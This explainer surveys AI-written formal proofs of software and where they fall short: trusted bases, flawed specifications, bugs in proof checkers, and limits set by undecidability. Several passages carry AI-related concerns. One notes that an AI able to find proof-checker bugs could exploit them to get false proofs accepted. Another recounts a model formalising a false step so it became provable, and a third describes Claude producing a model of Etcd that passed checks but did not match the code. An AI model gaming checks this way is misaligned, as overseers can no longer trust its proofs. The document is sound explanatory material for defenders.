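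Newer models have made it easier to prove existing software correct. On seven proofs that Ho and colleagues expected to take a person hours each, Claude Opus 5 was the only one of three models to finish every proof in a single session. It was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps when it was new, but only with a person acting as its "project manager". In July 2025, category.xyz's team spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction their blockchain accepts can pay its fee. Their *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says it wouldn't be surprising if agents could now do more than 95% of that work, but this is a guess, as the team hasn't repeated the proof.

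*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified two cryptographic libraries already in production without changing any executable code. One full verification took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. People had already supplied the contracts, which state what each public function must do, and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. In work outside cryptography, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard that defines the zlib format, according to OpenNET.

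### Signal and ordinary PCs

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code in November 2026 to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. They say the Lean proof is more than three million lines long, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at about 6.5 million. As in Anthropic's study, the proof is about a harness, in this case one that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages, so it does not cover everything in Signal's library, libsignal.

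Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. DeepMind also made a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had fixed earlier. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, although two known bugs are a small test.

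A proof about the code can at best show that breaking Signal is as hard as solving the mathematical problems behind its ciphers. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, so the theorem does not show that the ciphers are unbreakable.

Anthropic's theorems have a more practical gap: they apply to RISC-V processors, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to close this gap in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that by 30 October they had proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program built with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

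Before it reaches the programmer's own code, even a simple C program on x86 with glibc runs through about ten times as many different instructions as on RISC-V with the smaller C library that Anthropic used. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text, in the version for Zellic's processor, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the smaller library. The theorem applies only to one specific processor, assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and still holds if the program crashes during start-up. The same method worked for x86, but it took more effort.

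### When no proof turns up

Anthropic also published the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the program has a bug that Claude missed or is correct for a reason that Claude did not find. The 239 successes therefore don't show that nearly all ordinary code is provable, and they come from libraries that fuzzers had already tested.

Searching for a bug and a proof at the same time helps, because an input that crashes the program shows that the program is incorrect. Andrews and Zhang's agents take this approach: when a statement about a function turns out to be false, they prove that it is false. If neither search succeeds, the answer is "unknown", as with the checker that could not approve Program 3.

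Anthropic's unproved targets have bounded inputs and memory, however, so undecidability is not why they remain unproved. Either they had no bug to report and no short enough proof, or Claude did not have enough time to find one.

Proving a whole system correct is also much harder than proving a harness correct. Anthropic and Zellic both modelled programs that do one thing at a time, and Aeneas does not support concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once and share data. Web servers and operating systems usually depend on concurrency. seL4's designers kept most of this difficulty out of the kernel by running it with interrupts mostly switched off. Someone defending an existing system can make similar changes where a proof fails, by replacing the part they can't prove correct with a simpler one that does the same job.

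## Checking what a finished proof depends on

People have to examine the *trusted base* of an AI-written proof, though they don't have to read the proof's millions of lines. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold for the running system, including the theorem, the axioms, the proof checker, the description of the machine and any unproved code the program relies on. It can be small, as in DeepMind's proof about Signal, but a mistake anywhere in it can invalidate the guarantee.

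A review of this kind can turn up a lot. SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct Labs, runs programs for RISC-V processors and produces a cryptographic certificate that it ran them correctly, so that other people need not run them again. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 RISC-V instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for only 51. The other 11 fell short in different ways:

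| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| 3 | There is no theorem. |
| 2 | The proof is unfinished. |
| 4 | The proof is unfinished, and the theorem describes loading one byte instead of two or four. |
| 1 | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other. |
| 1 | The theorem's assumptions exclude some valid inputs. |

### Reading the theorem

The contradictory assumptions were in the theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers. Someone had mistakenly copied an assumption from a neighbouring theorem, and together with the right one it required the same value to be both 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applied to no execution, and Lean accepted it because anything follows from a contradiction. SP1's implementation of the instruction was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove after the assumption was fixed.

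AI models make this mistake too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

JALR, the instruction whose theorem was too narrow, makes a program jump to another address. It adds two numbers and sets the lowest binary digit of the sum to 0. SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4, so it did not cover a sum such as 4,001, for which RISC-V requires a jump to 4,000. The official RISC-V tests exposed the bug, and SP1 crashed on such inputs while generating a certificate. An attacker might have used this to stop the service, though not to obtain a certificate for a wrong result. The assumption was marked as unproved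 in a comment beside the theorem. After the discovery, a colleague of Gunton's had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether those assumptions were reasonable for RISC-V. The audit found the SLTI mistake and the wrong load sizes.

A specification can also contain an ordinary slip. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports one in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Part of the ML-KEM standard requires multiplying a number x by 3,329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor first and then round down:

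⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

The libcrux specification had 1,664 where this formula has 2^(d−1). The number 1,664 is right for the reverse operation, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of 0.

The running code used the right formula, so this mistake did not make the library's results wrong. But it meant that no valid proof could have used this specification to connect the code to the published standard.

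The error in the specification is real, and anyone can confirm it with a calculator. Symbolic Software's post slightly overstates it by claiming that the specification was wrong for every input, since both formulas give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0. The post is also openly hostile, and Symbolic Software was in a bitter dispute with Cryspen over earlier bug reports.

Cryspen's chief research scientist answered the earlier reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that the project documented which parts of libcrux were still unverified. He wrote this before Symbolic Software reported the constant, so it does not address that error. He did acknowledge that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, had twice found mistakes in their specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

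Even a specification with no mistakes may not describe what users want. The function leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, and the programmer Hillel Wayne collects versions of it with formal proofs. In *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad*, Plant gave four of them the word "résumé", with each accent stored as a separate character, and asked them to pad it with dashes to a length of 10. A reader would expect four dashes, but the Java, Haskell and Lean versions added two, and the Rust version added none.

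All four proofs were valid and showed that the result had the required length, but the languages do not all measure length the same way. Haskell and Lean counted the accents separately, Java counted 16-bit units, and Rust counted bytes. Plant admits setting up the Rust version unfairly. Run another way, it would have matched Haskell and Lean. Wayne agreed in Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) that the proven property is only a rough proxy for text that lines up on the screen. The real property is much harder to state, because it depends on the font and on Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long.

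People can also test a theorem the way Andrews and Zhang's reviewing agent does, by checking whether it still holds for a broken program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) with IronFleet, which keeps copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet carries out a repeated request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch this off, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the theorem did not cover this behaviour and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove.

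### Axioms and unfinished proofs

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. One false axiom can make every statement provable, so a reader should ask for the full list of axioms a proof depends on, which Lean can print.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why. The security company had found an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code disagreed. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original text. This made it possible to prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction to prove anything else, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean 4.33.1 marked the short proof as correct. But the proof used a command called native_decide, which relies on the results of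 compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. This dependence was visible in the proof's list of axioms, which contained an extra entry from native_decide besides Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean team fixed the disagreement within five days.

An unusual axiom can still be true. The SP1 proofs use four unusual axioms. Two state that a certain memory check always succeeds, which is true for SP1, but Lean could not process the loop that performs the check. Another states that an optional memory-protection feature is off. With the feature on, SP1 may run instructions without checking that they belong to the loaded program, and the proofs do not cover that case. By contrast, *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) reports that researchers showed an axiom in the CompCert compiler's proof to be false, and that a compiled program could therefore give a different result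 from its source code.

Proof languages also let people postpone proving a step. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof is "sorry", and six of SP1's theorems about loading data from memory depended on it.

The gaps in libcrux were in its build settings, which by default made the checker accept certain slow modules without checking them. One of these modules contained the claim that a routine for reading 12-bit numbers produces only numbers that fit into a single bit. The project's documentation listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every proposed change must pass re-verification of all the code, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found nothing that turned on checking for the slow modules.

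### Which checkers accepted the proof

Proof checkers are programs and have bugs. On 28 July 2026, the Lean project released a fix for a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs (Lean, 2026). The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, even when users followed the recommended procedure for proofs they did not trust. A week earlier, the project had fixed another kernel bug, which a researcher had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI that can find such bugs could also exploit them to get a false proof accepted.

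The usual protection is to run a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, built a false proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda and so passed both checkers. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

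The second checker also has to be independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had carried that part over from the official kernel. The Lean project now runs more than a dozen checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and C#, on a common set of tests. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* goes further by verifying a Lean checker in Lean. Such a proof cannot show that Lean's logic is consistent, but the work has already exposed one bug that would have let false theorems through.

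### The model of the machine

A formal proof is about a mathematical model of the program and the machine, so people have to check that the model matches the real ones. If a tool translates the code by fixed rules, they can check the rules once, but a translation written by a language model may describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus recount that researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

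The SP1 repository doesn't record which version of SP1 the proofs describe, so a reader can't be sure that the proofs apply to the version in use.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) favours proofs about compiled machine code, like Anthropic's, because people then don't have to trust the compiler or a model of the programming language. They must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

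Proofs about source code require more trust because the program also relies on code the proof doesn't cover. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which Claude ran 105 million fuzz tests on lean-zip. The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. When n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as the adding service's did, and the program wrote past the end of a tiny buffer. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow.

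A model may also leave out a limit of the real machine. Verified code in Verdi, another system for keeping servers in agreement, ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not account for stack memory. Hardware can leak information in ways the model omits, as the Spectre attacks showed five years after the proof of confidentiality for seL4. Faulty memory chips can corrupt data that a correct program has stored.

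### The code around the proof

Verified code usually relies on unverified code to reach the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues examined this boundary in IronFleet, Verdi and a third system, Chapar. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the connecting code and the libraries it used, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. One bug in Verdi let a malicious client hide a second command inside the first, because Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in the data that clients sent. Another could destroy data, because Verdi erased its old backup before it had finished writing the new one.

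Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, although such protocols are hard to get right and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, and the study may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. But the pattern matches CompCert, where the bugs that Csmith found were also outside the verified part.

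Later cases mostly fit this pattern. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader, which crashed on a file whose stated size was enormous and false. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, describes 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that left some Signal users unable to decrypt messages because the code handled byte order differently on different processors. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included the wrong constant and the false claim about 12-bit numbers.

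A system with a proof might still be broken into for these reasons, but none of them follows from the halting problem or Rice's theorem. Undecidability can leave people without a proof, but in these cases they had one, or thought they did, and it covered less than they believed. Most of the repairs were mundane, such as correcting a constant or deleting a copied assumption.

Developers can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verifying the communication code would have prevented five of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer. They found no such bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems. Where a proof is impractical, developers can focus their tests on the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

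Better development practices also help. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that Amazon handled them differently. According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of the paper, Amazon claims to have verified only parts of its library, re-checks the proofs after every code change, and records what it has proved for which processors.

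### The attacker

If the theorem, axioms, checkers, machine model and surrounding code are all in order, the program is correct, but whether it is secure depends on who attacks it and what its users want to protect. *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, an essay from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, argues that security has no meaning without a *threat model*, which specifies both. The users of a messaging app mainly want their messages to stay private, while an online shop may care more about staying open. An attacker who can run programs on the same computer, or steal it, can do things that someone sending requests over the internet can't. A proof of security therefore holds only for a stated threat model, and has to change when the threats or the users' needs change.

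The essay is right about this, and its point is easy to forget when a company announces "verified software". Keles would rather people said which properties they had verified, and for which program. It is also impossible to be certain that a list of properties for a whole system is complete, because people often recognise a necessary property only after an attacker has violated it, as Böhme's survey of past attacks illustrates.

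A proof with these dependencies is still useful. Even according to the essay, a proof of correctness stays true of its program and specification however the threat model changes. Bhargavan argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers and testers can concentrate on the rest. Gunton considers a theorem with extra assumptions useful because security experts can use the assumptions to decide where to look. A proof that covers every request an attacker could send over the internet does not protect a server from someone who walks into the building, but if the proof's other assumptions hold, an attacker would have to enter the building to get into the server.

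## Recognising where undecidability still limits a defender

The halting problem seldom limits defenders who write the software themselves, choose what to prove about it and can discard any draft they cannot verify. Defenders lose much of that freedom when they have to judge somebody else's code.

### Code that somebody else chose

Virus scanners are the oldest example. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no scanner can always determine correctly from a program's text whether it is a virus. The proof uses a program that runs the scanner on its own text. If the scanner labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, and if the scanner labels it safe, the program infects other files. The scanner is wrong either way, just as D was wrong about G.

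*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Some useful programs fit this definition. One of Cohen's examples, with the user's permission, compresses another program to save space and attaches a copy of itself to decompress that program later. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself also fits, so a defender can't simply block every program that behaves like a virus.

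Scanners can still be useful. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. For example, one virus wrote 1234567 in the first line of each file it infected, so a modified "run" command could refuse to run files that began that way. An attacker who knew about the check could change the number to 123456, and the defender could then update the check. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses. Evans (2017) likewise wrote that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

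Cohen thought in 1987 that the only provably safe policy was to isolate whole groups of users from one another, which is unacceptable to people who want to use each other's work. Sandboxing a single program is far less disruptive. Cohen also described a milder restriction for some systems. For example, if a mail system can only display the files it receives, no file can spread a virus through it.

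Plug-ins present the same problem, as do programs that AI agents send one another. Suppose a text editor accepts plug-ins written in a general-purpose language. Nobody can correctly sort all possible plug-ins into harmless and harmful ones, but a spelling checker only needs to receive a text and return a list of words. If the editor gives it no other access and limits its running time, a malicious spelling checker can do little worse than return a bad list. The Ethereum blockchain, which runs programs written by strangers, also limits running time. Pérez-Acle notes that it gives every transaction a computation budget.

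Plug-ins are hard to secure when they need dangerous permissions to do their job. A backup plug-in has to read private files and send data to another computer, and a sandbox that allows this may also allow theft. The defender can restrict the plug-in to a fixed destination and encrypt the data first, require the supplier to prove the plug-in is safe, or write the plug-in from scratch. All three options have drawbacks, and a company that has promised to run every harmless plug-in can't keep that promise by requiring proofs or writing its own replacements.

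Some defenders have a trained model predict whether code is safe. Pérez-Acle's results imply that such a classifier must make a mistake or give no answer on some program of about its own size. Randomness doesn't remove the limit. If a classifier flipped coins and was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, one could add up the probabilities of the runs that lead to each answer until one answer's total passed 1/2. That would give a deterministic checker that was always right, which is impossible.

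### Specifications that contain an open question

Even a defender who writes every program can be unable to prove one correct if somebody else chooses the specification. For example, the specification might be "print 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and print 0 if it is false". One of two trivial programs, "print 1" and "print 0", meets it, but proving either one correct would settle the conjecture, which nobody has yet done.

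No method can turn every achievable specification into a program with a proof. If one could, somebody could decide the halting problem for any program P and input x by giving the method the specification "print 1 if P stops on x, and print 0 if it does not", running the resulting program and reading the answer. The exhaustive search through programs and proofs must therefore run forever on some specifications of this kind, even though either a program that just prints 1 or a program that just prints 0 meets each of them.

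Security specifications rarely have this form, but cryptography is an important exception. Users of a messaging app want nobody else to be able to read their messages in any feasible amount of time. A general proof of this for a public-key cipher would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody has yet proved or disproved this. Defenders usually assume that the cipher is hard to break and prove the rest, as DeepMind did for Signal.

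Code that looks ordinary might also raise hard questions. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, Ron Pressler gives a ten-line version of the Goldbach program with only simple loops and subtraction. One function tests whether a number is prime, and the other searches for two primes with the right sum and crashes if it finds none. Pressler asks whether anyone would recognise the difficulty if Goldbach had never stated the conjecture.

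Suppose a function takes an even number greater than 2, searches for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. Proving that it never crashes would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, so a defender probably can't do it and could waste a long time trying. But the defender can change the code to return 0 instead of crashing. The new version obviously never crashes, whether or not the conjecture is true. Nobody can yet prove that it always finds two primes, but the program's security no longer depends on that.

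### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Gödel's two incompleteness theorems concern any theory T that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), has proofs that an algorithm can check, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic. The first theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in T. The second is that T cannot prove its own consistency.

Both follow from a version of Pérez-Acle's self-referring program q:

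```
q:
    for every text t, in order of length:
        if t is a proof in T that q never opens the safe:
            open the safe
```

If T proved that q never opens the safe, q would find the proof and open the safe. T could then also prove that q opens the safe, from the steps of q's run, so T would prove a contradiction. Since T is consistent, no such proof exists. The search therefore never ends, and "q never opens the safe" is a true safety statement that T cannot prove.

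The argument in the last paragraph can be formalised in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then q never opens the safe". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that q never opens the safe, which a consistent T cannot do.

The hard part is showing that T can carry out that argument. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) needed about 4,600 lines for the second theorem, on top of 7,700 for the first. Much of the extra work was proving, inside T, that if T proves a certain kind of statement, then T also proves that the statement is provable in T. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) handles this step with a function that turns any proof of Gödel's unprovable sentence into a proof that 0 = 1.

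No defender needs q, but the second theorem seems more worrying, because a defender might want to certify its own proof checker.

### Certifying a proof checker

T may well prove that a checker's code applies T's rules correctly, since this is an ordinary statement about a program. It is easily confused with the claim that T's rules never lead to a contradiction, which Gödel's second theorem prevents T from proving.

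John Harrison, who verified the core of the proof checker HOL Light, wrote that proving a proof checker consistent requires a logic stronger than its own. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* calls this potentially misleading, because people have taken it to mean that nobody can verify a checker in its own logic. It recommends that toolmakers concentrate on the code and leave the logic to logicians. This seems right for security, since attackers exploit faults in code. According to Harrison, nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables.

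Proving that the logic itself is consistent takes a stronger theory, though sometimes only slightly stronger. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) uses the proof checker Isabelle to study the logic behind several proof checkers, including Isabelle itself. Without the axiom of infinity, which says that infinitely many objects exist, this logic has a model with a single object and two truth values, and Isabelle can prove it consistent. With the axioms of infinity and choice, the logic is about as strong as the core of Isabelle's own, so the proof needs an added axiom that provides a large enough universe of sets. Each type in the logic needs only sets that can be reached from the whole numbers by forming the set of all subsets finitely many times.

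Coq and Lean face a similar limit. Their logics arrange types in levels called universes, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) notes that one can hope to prove the version with n universes consistent only in a theory with n + 1. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore has to trust a slightly stronger theory.

Proving each theory consistent in a stronger one gives a sceptic little reassurance, because each proof assumes more than it proves. Mathematicians trust set theory mainly because of intuition and long experience. But the lack of a consistency proof doesn't help an attacker, who would have to find an actual contradiction to exploit the logic itself. Nobody has found one in standard set theory.

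*The Provability of Consistency* (2019) disputes the usual reading of the second theorem. It argues that the theorem excludes only a proof of one particular formula, and that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can formalise a different proof of its own consistency. Less controversially, set theory can prove any finite selection of its own axioms consistent, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions. A proof about a web server uses only finitely many axioms, so set theory can prove those axioms consistent. This reassures only people who already trust the other axioms used in the consistency proof.

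### Löb's theorem and an AI's successor

An AI defender might eventually want to replace itself with a better version, and redlizard's one reservation about proofs, Löb's theorem, applies here. The theorem states that

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

It follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves the sentence in quotation marks, and let T′ be T with the added axiom "S is false". T′ then proves that T does not prove S. But if T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. "S is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

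*Formalizing the presumption of independence* says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* applies this to an agent that designs a successor and wants to verify it before switching it on.

Suppose an AI defender installs a new program only if it has a proof in T that the program is safe. Its successor will follow the same policy, and the defender wants to prove in T that the successor will install only safe programs. It can prove that the successor checks proofs correctly. It must also prove in T that, for every program the successor might consider, if T proves the program is safe, then the program is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for programs it already proves safe. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls an agent's inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle.

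The successor may still be safe. If T's theorems about safety are true, every program that the successor installs is safe, and so is every program that later successors install under the same policy. But T cannot prove in general that its theorems about safety are true. The defender can add this as an assumption, which is no more than people assume when they rely on a Lean proof. Adding it creates a stronger theory, though, and a successor that used that theory would need another assumption. Keeping T fixed for all successors avoids this, but then the logic can never improve.

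Much of the successor's security doesn't depend on future proofs. If the successor contains the copy routine, T can prove directly that the routine never writes outside its buffer. If it runs new programs in a sandbox, T may be able to prove that the sandbox confines any program. The Löbian obstacle matters mainly for new programs that must have dangerous powers and that the defender has to authorise before anyone has written them.

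*Formalizing the presumption of independence* also considers systems that weigh arguments without demanding proof. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these systems, so they may be able to trust themselves. But their conclusions would be estimates that new arguments could overturn.

### Programs that always stop, without a proof

Some programs always stop although Peano arithmetic can't prove it. The best-known example computes a sequence devised by the mathematician Reuben Goodstein. The program writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. Next, it replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on until it reaches 0. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60, and reaches 0 only after more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

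Goodstein proved in 1944 that every starting number eventually leads to 0. The function that counts the steps is therefore total, meaning it has a value for every input. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this function is total, although stronger theories such as set theory can.

A programmer can also avoid the question by adding a counter that makes the program return "gave up" after a million steps. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the new program stops. It returns "gave up" when it starts from 4, but no computer could have finished that calculation anyway.

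A defender usually loses nothing by setting a time limit, because a server has to abandon requests that take too long anyway. Cohen wrote in 1987 that protection against denial of service requires detecting which programs halt, which is undecidable. A system with a time limit doesn't need to detect this, because it cuts off any program that takes too long, including some that would have stopped a second later. Where cutting a program off is itself a failure, as in an aircraft's flight controls, the developers have to prove that the program finishes in time.

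### Finite machines and the budget theorem

On a real computer, the difficulty is computing time, not undecidability. A program with m bits of memory, including the record of its position in its own code, has at most 2^m states. Running it for 2^m steps would therefore settle in principle whether it ever opens the safe, because by then it has either done so or begun to repeat itself.

One might hope to get the answer sooner by analysing the program's text. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that this can't work for every program. Suppose that a checker D takes any program and any limit T, and always answers correctly whether the program keeps the safe closed for its first T steps. One can then write the following program:

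```
d_T:
    run D on the text of d_T with the limit T
    if D answers "permitted": open the safe
    otherwise: stop
```

If D answers "permitted" with a few steps to spare, d_T opens the safe before the limit, so D is wrong. If D answers "forbidden", d_T never opens the safe, so D is wrong again. D can be right only if it answers "permitted" too late for d_T to open the safe within the limit.

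Let t be the number of steps D takes on d_T, and let ℓ be the length of D's input in bits. On a standard model of a computer, running D inside another program takes at most a constant factor longer than running it directly. This gives

c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where c and c₀ are constants that do not depend on T. Since ℓ grows only with the logarithm of T, t must be at least roughly T/c. The text of d_T stays short because it only has to contain D, a few fixed instructions and the number T. Raising T from a million to a trillion adds about 20 bits to the text but multiplies D's minimum running time by about a million.

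Setting T = 2^m gives the earlier result that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs with m bits of memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has m ≈ 1.4 × 10^11. The checker also needs nearly m bits of memory, because otherwise one of the programs it has to check would have enough memory to run the checker on that program's own code and then do the opposite of the checker's output.

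These limits apply to checkers that are right about every program. A proof about one program can be far shorter than the list of its states. The eight short arguments for the copy routine cover every possible message without anyone running the routine on them. The theorem also leaves open whether a supplier could always attach a short proof that is quick to check. Pérez-Acle points out that if suppliers could, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, and nobody knows whether that is so.

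### How often the worst case turns up

Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs give some idea of how rare difficult cases are when nobody is trying to create them. The sample had 200,000 programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs had opened the safe by their sixth step, and the slowest did so at step 123. An 8-step test missed up to about 30% of the unsafe programs at any one length, a 16-step test up to 2.9%, and a 32-step test up to 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample.

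Defeating such a test on purpose takes almost no skill. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3, so with d = 500 it passes a test of 1,000 steps. Another targets a gatekeeper that has a limit of 1,024 steps but runs each program for only 512. The program waits until the gatekeeper has approved it, then opens the safe at step 515.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The contrast between random and hostile programs supports this, but the percentages don't carry over to real software, which often runs for billions of steps before it does anything wrong and rarely looks like random instructions. The practical question for a defender is who wrote the code, because an attacker will look for the weak spot in the checker that the defender's own programmers have every reason to avoid.

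### Can builders choose the easy cases?

Pressler doubts that good intentions help much. He starts from the same construction as the budget theorem, which shows that no general method can predict what a program will do faster than running it. Studying many inputs together doesn't help in general either, because K inputs can still take about K times as much work as one.

Pressler then considers languages in which every loop must have a counter that guarantees it will end, and finds that this restriction can't make verification much easier. This is because adding a counter that starts at 2^100 to every loop would make almost any program meet the requirement without changing what it does in practice.

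Even in a language with only true-or-false variables and function calls, and no loops or recursion, a program's result can be very hard to work out. In Pressler's example, each short function in a chain calls the next one with both "true" and "false" and combines the answers with "and" or "or". Working out the final answer means deciding whether a statement of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d, and so on, for which this formula is true" holds. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

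Pressler argues that programmers can't avoid the difficulty by verifying small modules separately either, because "correctness doesn't decompose." This claim is stronger than the research he cites, which concerns arbitrary modules and found only that the problem is "probably not tractable" when the number of modules is treated as small. The seL4 team found that re-proving the kernel was quick after a small addition but slow after a large one.

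Builders don't have to verify arbitrary programs, as Pressler largely grants. He writes that people who use formal proofs develop the program and the proof together, often restricting the program severely to make a proof possible, and that nothing prevents us from verifying some programs for some properties. He concludes that no generally useful language makes every program feasible to verify. This doesn't prevent a defender from proving a particular web server secure.

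Pressler, however, argues that building software to be "correct by construction" does not make it easy to prove correct. If writing programs in the right language made the proof easy, one could easily verify any Python program by translating it into that language, but no easy method can verify every program.

This shows that nobody can easily translate every program into a provable one that does exactly the same thing. A builder usually doesn't need an exact match. The copy routine has to copy messages safely, but it doesn't have to reproduce everything the faulty first version did. Pressler's objection is stronger when a replacement must match old software exactly because customers may depend on behaviour that nobody specified. In that case the builder can't choose a program that is easier to prove, and the proof may take a great deal of work.

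He proposed studying the programs people actually write and looking for useful local properties, such as memory safety, that are practical to prove. Claude's 239 proofs about ordinary libraries are some evidence that many such programs are manageable, although the proofs took an enormous amount of computation.

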